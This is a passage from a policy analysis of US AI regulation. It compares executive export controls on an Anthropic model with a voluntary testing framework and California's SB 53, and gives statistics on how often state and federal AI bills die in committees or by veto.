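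Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). By early November, the government was refusing to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

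In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covers. It was also unclear whether participating companies may share their models with other governments. That could matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers, and companies need to protect unreleased models. But the government could publish the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners and a way to appeal without helping attackers.

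### Executive action and legislation compared

| | Export controls on Anthropic | Voluntary framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Two months to design | About a year from introduction to taking effect |
| Scope | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Models with advanced hacking abilities, if developers take part | Catastrophic risks, at all developers above a computing threshold |
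| Transparency | Private letter, later leaked | Unpublished as of early November 2026 | Public text, hearings and votes |
| Ways to end it | Another letter | A decision by the administration | Repeal, a court ruling or federal preemption |

Speed is the best argument for executive action, because legislators could not have responded to a newly discovered flaw in three days. If Fable 5 really had given criminals a new way to attack hospitals or power stations, waiting for a bill would have been unreasonable.

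However, its scope was a poor fit for that danger. Export law restricts who can use a technology, so under Lutnick's letter an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not. The letter protected people from American criminals only because Anthropic had to turn the models off for everyone. Controls on releases also miss dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face hack, which began during internal testing. SB 53 did not prevent the hack either, but its reporting duties at least cover internal use.

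### Fast restraint and lasting restraint

These cases weaken the idea that veto points leave the federal government unable to restrain AI developers. Biden signed an order imposing a reporting duty, and Lutnick interrupted the sale of a leading model by letter. Neither needed a new law, because they used statutes that Congress had passed in 1950 and 2018, though few members probably expected those statutes to be applied to chatbots.

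Veto points can even protect this kind of restraint. If most members of Congress had wanted to end the controls on Anthropic but Trump had wanted to keep them, Congress would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Members could ask questions, as Rep. Liccardo's office did in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), but Lutnick did not need their approval.

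The executive can end this protection whenever it changes its mind. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day, and Lutnick ended the controls after 18 days of talks. A developer planning several years of safety spending can't rely on either kind of rule staying in place, whereas repealing SB 53 would take both chambers of California's legislature and normally the governor.

It is also hard to tell whether an official with this much discretion is acting for safety reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and noted that the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported that the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, which led some observers to suspect the government was singling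 it out.

The America First Policy Institute presents the controls as a response to evidence that users could strip the models' safeguards, which kept the models from China. On the public evidence, the controls did little for safety. Rival models that could write the same exploit code, including a Chinese one, stayed available, and government testers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 were extremely strong. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back on sale. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish, and they may reasonably have feared that a small flaw would lead to a larger one.

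In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic still supported a government power to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. The FRONTIER Act's time limits on suspensions and the court challenges discussed in the Senate talks would move toward such a process. Developers that had opposed any such power might now prefer a statute with those limits to another directive by letter.

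## How many AI bills die, and where

Most AI bills die without a veto or a public fight. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, and 145 became law, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. A single failed bill, even a famous one, is therefore weak evidence that AI regulation faces unusual resistance. To judge whether it does, we need to know what counts as an AI bill and how often bills of any kind fail.

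### What the trackers count

MultiState, which follows bills for clients, defines AI legislation very broadly, counting bills on self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, task forces to study AI, and spending on AI education. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers, tracks AI legislation generally. An NCSL staff member gave the rounded totals below at a conference covered by PYMNTS (2025).

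| Tracker | Bills counted | Introduced in 2025 | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Almost anything related to AI | 1,208 | 145 (12%) |
| NCSL | AI legislation generally | About 1,000 | About 100 (10%) |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills affecting private-sector AI | 210 | 20 (10%), including some awaiting a governor's decision |

Trackers get different totals even when they try to count the same thing. An NCSL list of bills on private-sector AI had 589 entries in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), and that is almost three times the Future of Privacy Forum's total. For 2024, MultiState counted 635 AI bills and 99 new laws, while the software trade group BSA (2024) counted almost 700 bills and researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University counted 470.

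Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine, a group that represents start-ups (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026). New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025 (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026).

MultiState estimates that less than 15% of all state bills become law on average, so AI bills seem to fail about as often as other bills. Its 12% figure for AI bills in 2025 is probably a little low. New York legislators often introduce matching bills in both chambers to produce one law, and MultiState counts both. Some bills that hadn't passed were also still pending at the end of the year, because 23 states let them carry over into 2026.

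Very few of these bills concern frontier models. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that of the 136 AI laws states had enacted by November, 65 dealt with deepfakes and only 26 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers. SB 53 was the only frontier safety law among them. The total gives it the same weight as an Oregon law that bars AI systems from using nursing titles.

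Both sides of the preemption debate have used these numbers. David Sacks cited 1,200 state AI bills as evidence of a patchwork, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) cited in response the 136 laws and the 26 that regulate companies. The smaller figures better measure what companies have to comply with, since a bill that dies in committee imposes no duties.

### Committees and governors

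The governors of California and New York, the two largest states with frontier AI laws, veto about one bill in seven. In California, Newsom vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills that reached him from 2019 to 2025, or 14%, according to *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (Micheli, 2025). His rate was 16% in 2024, the year of SB 1047, and 13% in 2025. In New York, Hochul vetoed 140 of 856 bills in 2025, or 16%. That share rises to 27% when it includes the bills she changed through negotiation, according to *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (New York Focus, 2025).

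Many more bills never reach a governor. California's sessions last two years, and a bill introduced in the first year can pass in the second, so a fair calculation has to cover both years. The table adds up the 2023 and 2024 figures from *California Bills* (Micheli, 2025).

| Outcome in California, 2023–24 | Bills | Share of those introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1,907 | 40% |
| Vetoed | 345 | 7% |
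| Never reached the governor | 2,569 | 53% |

For every bill that Newsom vetoed, more than seven died in the legislature. Some failed in floor votes, but committees stopped many others. In August 2024, the two appropriations committees blocked more than 270 of the 830 bills on their suspense files, according to CalMatters. That was more bills in one round than Newsom vetoed all year.

The committees were slightly more lenient in 2026. They held 259 of 969 bills (27%) in May, according to CalMatters, and about a quarter of 854 in August, according to the *Legislative Update* (2026) from CSAC, the association of California's counties. Suppose a costly bill goes on the suspense file in both chambers, has a one-in-four chance of dying there each time, and passes every other vote. It has a 44% chance of dying on the file and, at Newsom's usual veto rate, an 8% chance of surviving the file and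 then being vetoed.

The gap is wider in Kansas, where a Democratic governor faces a Republican legislature. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2026* (2026) records that 157 of 1,186 bills became law and that the governor vetoed 34. At least 995 bills therefore failed without a veto, or about 29 for each veto.

If governors nationwide vetoed AI bills at Newsom's average rate, the 145 that became law in 2025 would imply about 24 vetoes. More than 1,000 other bills never reached a governor, over 40 for each estimated veto, although that count includes duplicates and bills that carried over.

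Congress passes a much smaller share of its bills. Members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and 274 of them, less than 2%, became law. President Biden vetoed 13. Many proposals also become law inside larger bills, so the true success rate is somewhat higher. MultiState counted 107 AI bills in Congress in 2024, and at the ordinary rate about two would have become law. Congress's failure to pass a frontier bill is therefore not surprising in itself.

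### Whether governors treat frontier bills differently

Governors have received at least four broad frontier bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, and Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315. Four bills are too few to show that governors are harder on frontier regulation than on other subjects. Two of the four were vetoed or rewritten, a higher share than New York's 27%, but if each bill had a 27% chance of that treatment, governors would veto or rewrite at least two about 30% of the time.

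Bettors saw SB 1047 as riskier than an ordinary bill, since even their earlier odds of 46% that Newsom would sign it were well below the 84% of bills he signed that year. The lobbying against SB 1047 was a good reason to adjust a prediction down from that base rate.

### When to call a proposal blocked

A committee that drops a bill nobody supports has not blocked much, so it is useful to count a veto point as blocking a proposal only if the proposal had enough support to pass the previous stage, one identifiable person or body then stopped it, and no equivalent became law within two years. Two years is the length of a Congress and of most state legislative sessions, so sponsors have time to try again. The rule applies equally to proposals to regulate AI and proposals to deregulate it.

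If an equivalent does become law within the two years, the veto point only delayed the proposal. If a weaker version becomes law, the veto point diluted it. A large bill can have several of these outcomes at once, so it makes sense to classify its main provisions separately. For example, the veto of SB 1047 delayed the requirement for published safety plans by a year but blocked the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

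A simpler case of delay is California's bill requiring independent AI auditors to register with the state. LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI manipulated prices* reported that legislators used the suspense process to put the bill off until the next year. Newsom had signed the requirement by mid-September 2026. By contrast, Newsom vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before, according to Stocktonia (2025). Each should count as one blocked proposal, even though it adds two vetoes to the statistics.

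The two-year limit also makes some recent verdicts provisional. Youngkin vetoed Virginia's HB 2094 in March 2025, so its supporters have until March 2027 to pass an equivalent.

It can be hard to identify who stopped a bill. California's appropriations committees can amend a bill heavily without its author's consent, according to CSAC, and lawmakers settle the results in secret before the hearing. In such cases, it is sensible to name the committee as the one that stopped the bill, even if legislative leaders gave the instructions. Utah's HB 286 fails this part of the test because nobody is on record as having stopped it.

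The rule also tends to miss blocks at the first stage. If a chair refuses to schedule a popular bill for its first hearing, there is no earlier vote to show its support. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing advanced AI has this problem. Cosponsors and polls can suggest that such a bill would have passed, but they are weaker evidence than a vote.

### What the counts miss

Some proposals never become bills. California lowered its limit to 35 bills per legislator for the session that began in 2025, according to *A Historic Look at Bill Introductions in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2026). The state's 120 legislators can therefore introduce about 4,200 bills, compared with the 4,821 introduced in the previous session. The limit gives legislators less reason to introduce a bill that the governor will probably veto.

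Brennen looked for signs that federal pressure had discouraged state AI laws. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, though ten of the states without one were still in session. The states without a new law followed no obvious pattern. About 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted one, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

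States without new AI laws also had more BEAD broadband money on average, $921 million against $742 million. This is weak evidence that they were afraid to lose it, because Brennen calculated that the difference would reverse once California passed an AI law, as it later did. These figures cover AI laws of every kind, so they can't show whether Trump's order kept Republican states from passing frontier laws.

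Legislators also soften bills before a governor sees them. After a veto, they usually try again the next session, "often tailoring their proposals to avoid Newsom's veto pen", as CalMatters put it in 2024. If the governor signs the new version, the record doesn't show what the sponsor gave up. New York Focus captured some of this bargaining by counting 88 bills that Hochul changed by agreement, in addition to those she vetoed.

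A recorded yes vote may also overstate support if members expect the governor to stop the bill. About 60 of the bills Hochul vetoed in 2025 had passed unanimously, and New York Focus did not expect legislators to override any of the vetoes. Some of those bills could meet the first part of the rule without real majority support.

### Pivotal votes and gridlock

Even proposals with serious backing often fail. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 federal policy issues and found that most had led to no change in policy after four years. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) offers an explanation. When a bill needs more than a simple majority, the members whose votes complete the larger majority decide whether it passes, and they may prefer existing law to anything the middle of the chamber wants.

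Suppose we rank the 100 senators from the one who wants the weakest AI rules to the one who wants the strictest. To get past a filibuster, a bill that tightens the rules needs the 60 strictest senators, so the 41st senator from the weak end is pivotal. A bill that loosens the rules needs the 60 least strict senators, so the 60th is pivotal. If the 41st wants rules at 3 on a ten-point scale of strictness and the 60th wants 6, a law at 4 will stay there, even if most senators would prefer 5. Krehbiel calls the range between 3 and 6 the gridlock interval.

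A president who wants weak rules widens the interval. Tightening the law over a veto takes 67 senators, which makes the 34th senator pivotal. If that senator wants 2, any law between 2 and 6 is safe from change, assuming the House would also override any veto that the Senate would.

With no frontier law, the status quo is 0, which is outside the interval. The 34th senator would prefer a law at 3 to nothing, so the model predicts that Congress would pass something, but it has not. One explanation is that at least a third of senators want almost no duties on developers, which would move the edge of the interval close to 0. Another is that bills never get a vote. Krehbiel's model leaves out committees and party leaders, but Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that leaders keep bills off the House floor if most of their own party opposes them. Speaker Johnson's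 decision not to schedule AI safety bills in September 2026 fits that account better.

The model also treats an override as available whenever two-thirds of members prefer the bill to existing law. New York's unanimous bills show that this can be wrong, because legislators who will soon negotiate the budget with the governor may accept a veto they have the votes to overturn.

A committee chair has little reason to spend a week of hearings on a bill that will fall short of 60 votes in the Senate. Such a bill is counted as a committee death, although it died because of the filibuster. Because the counts show only where bills stop, they probably overstate the effect of committees and understate that of the filibuster and the veto.
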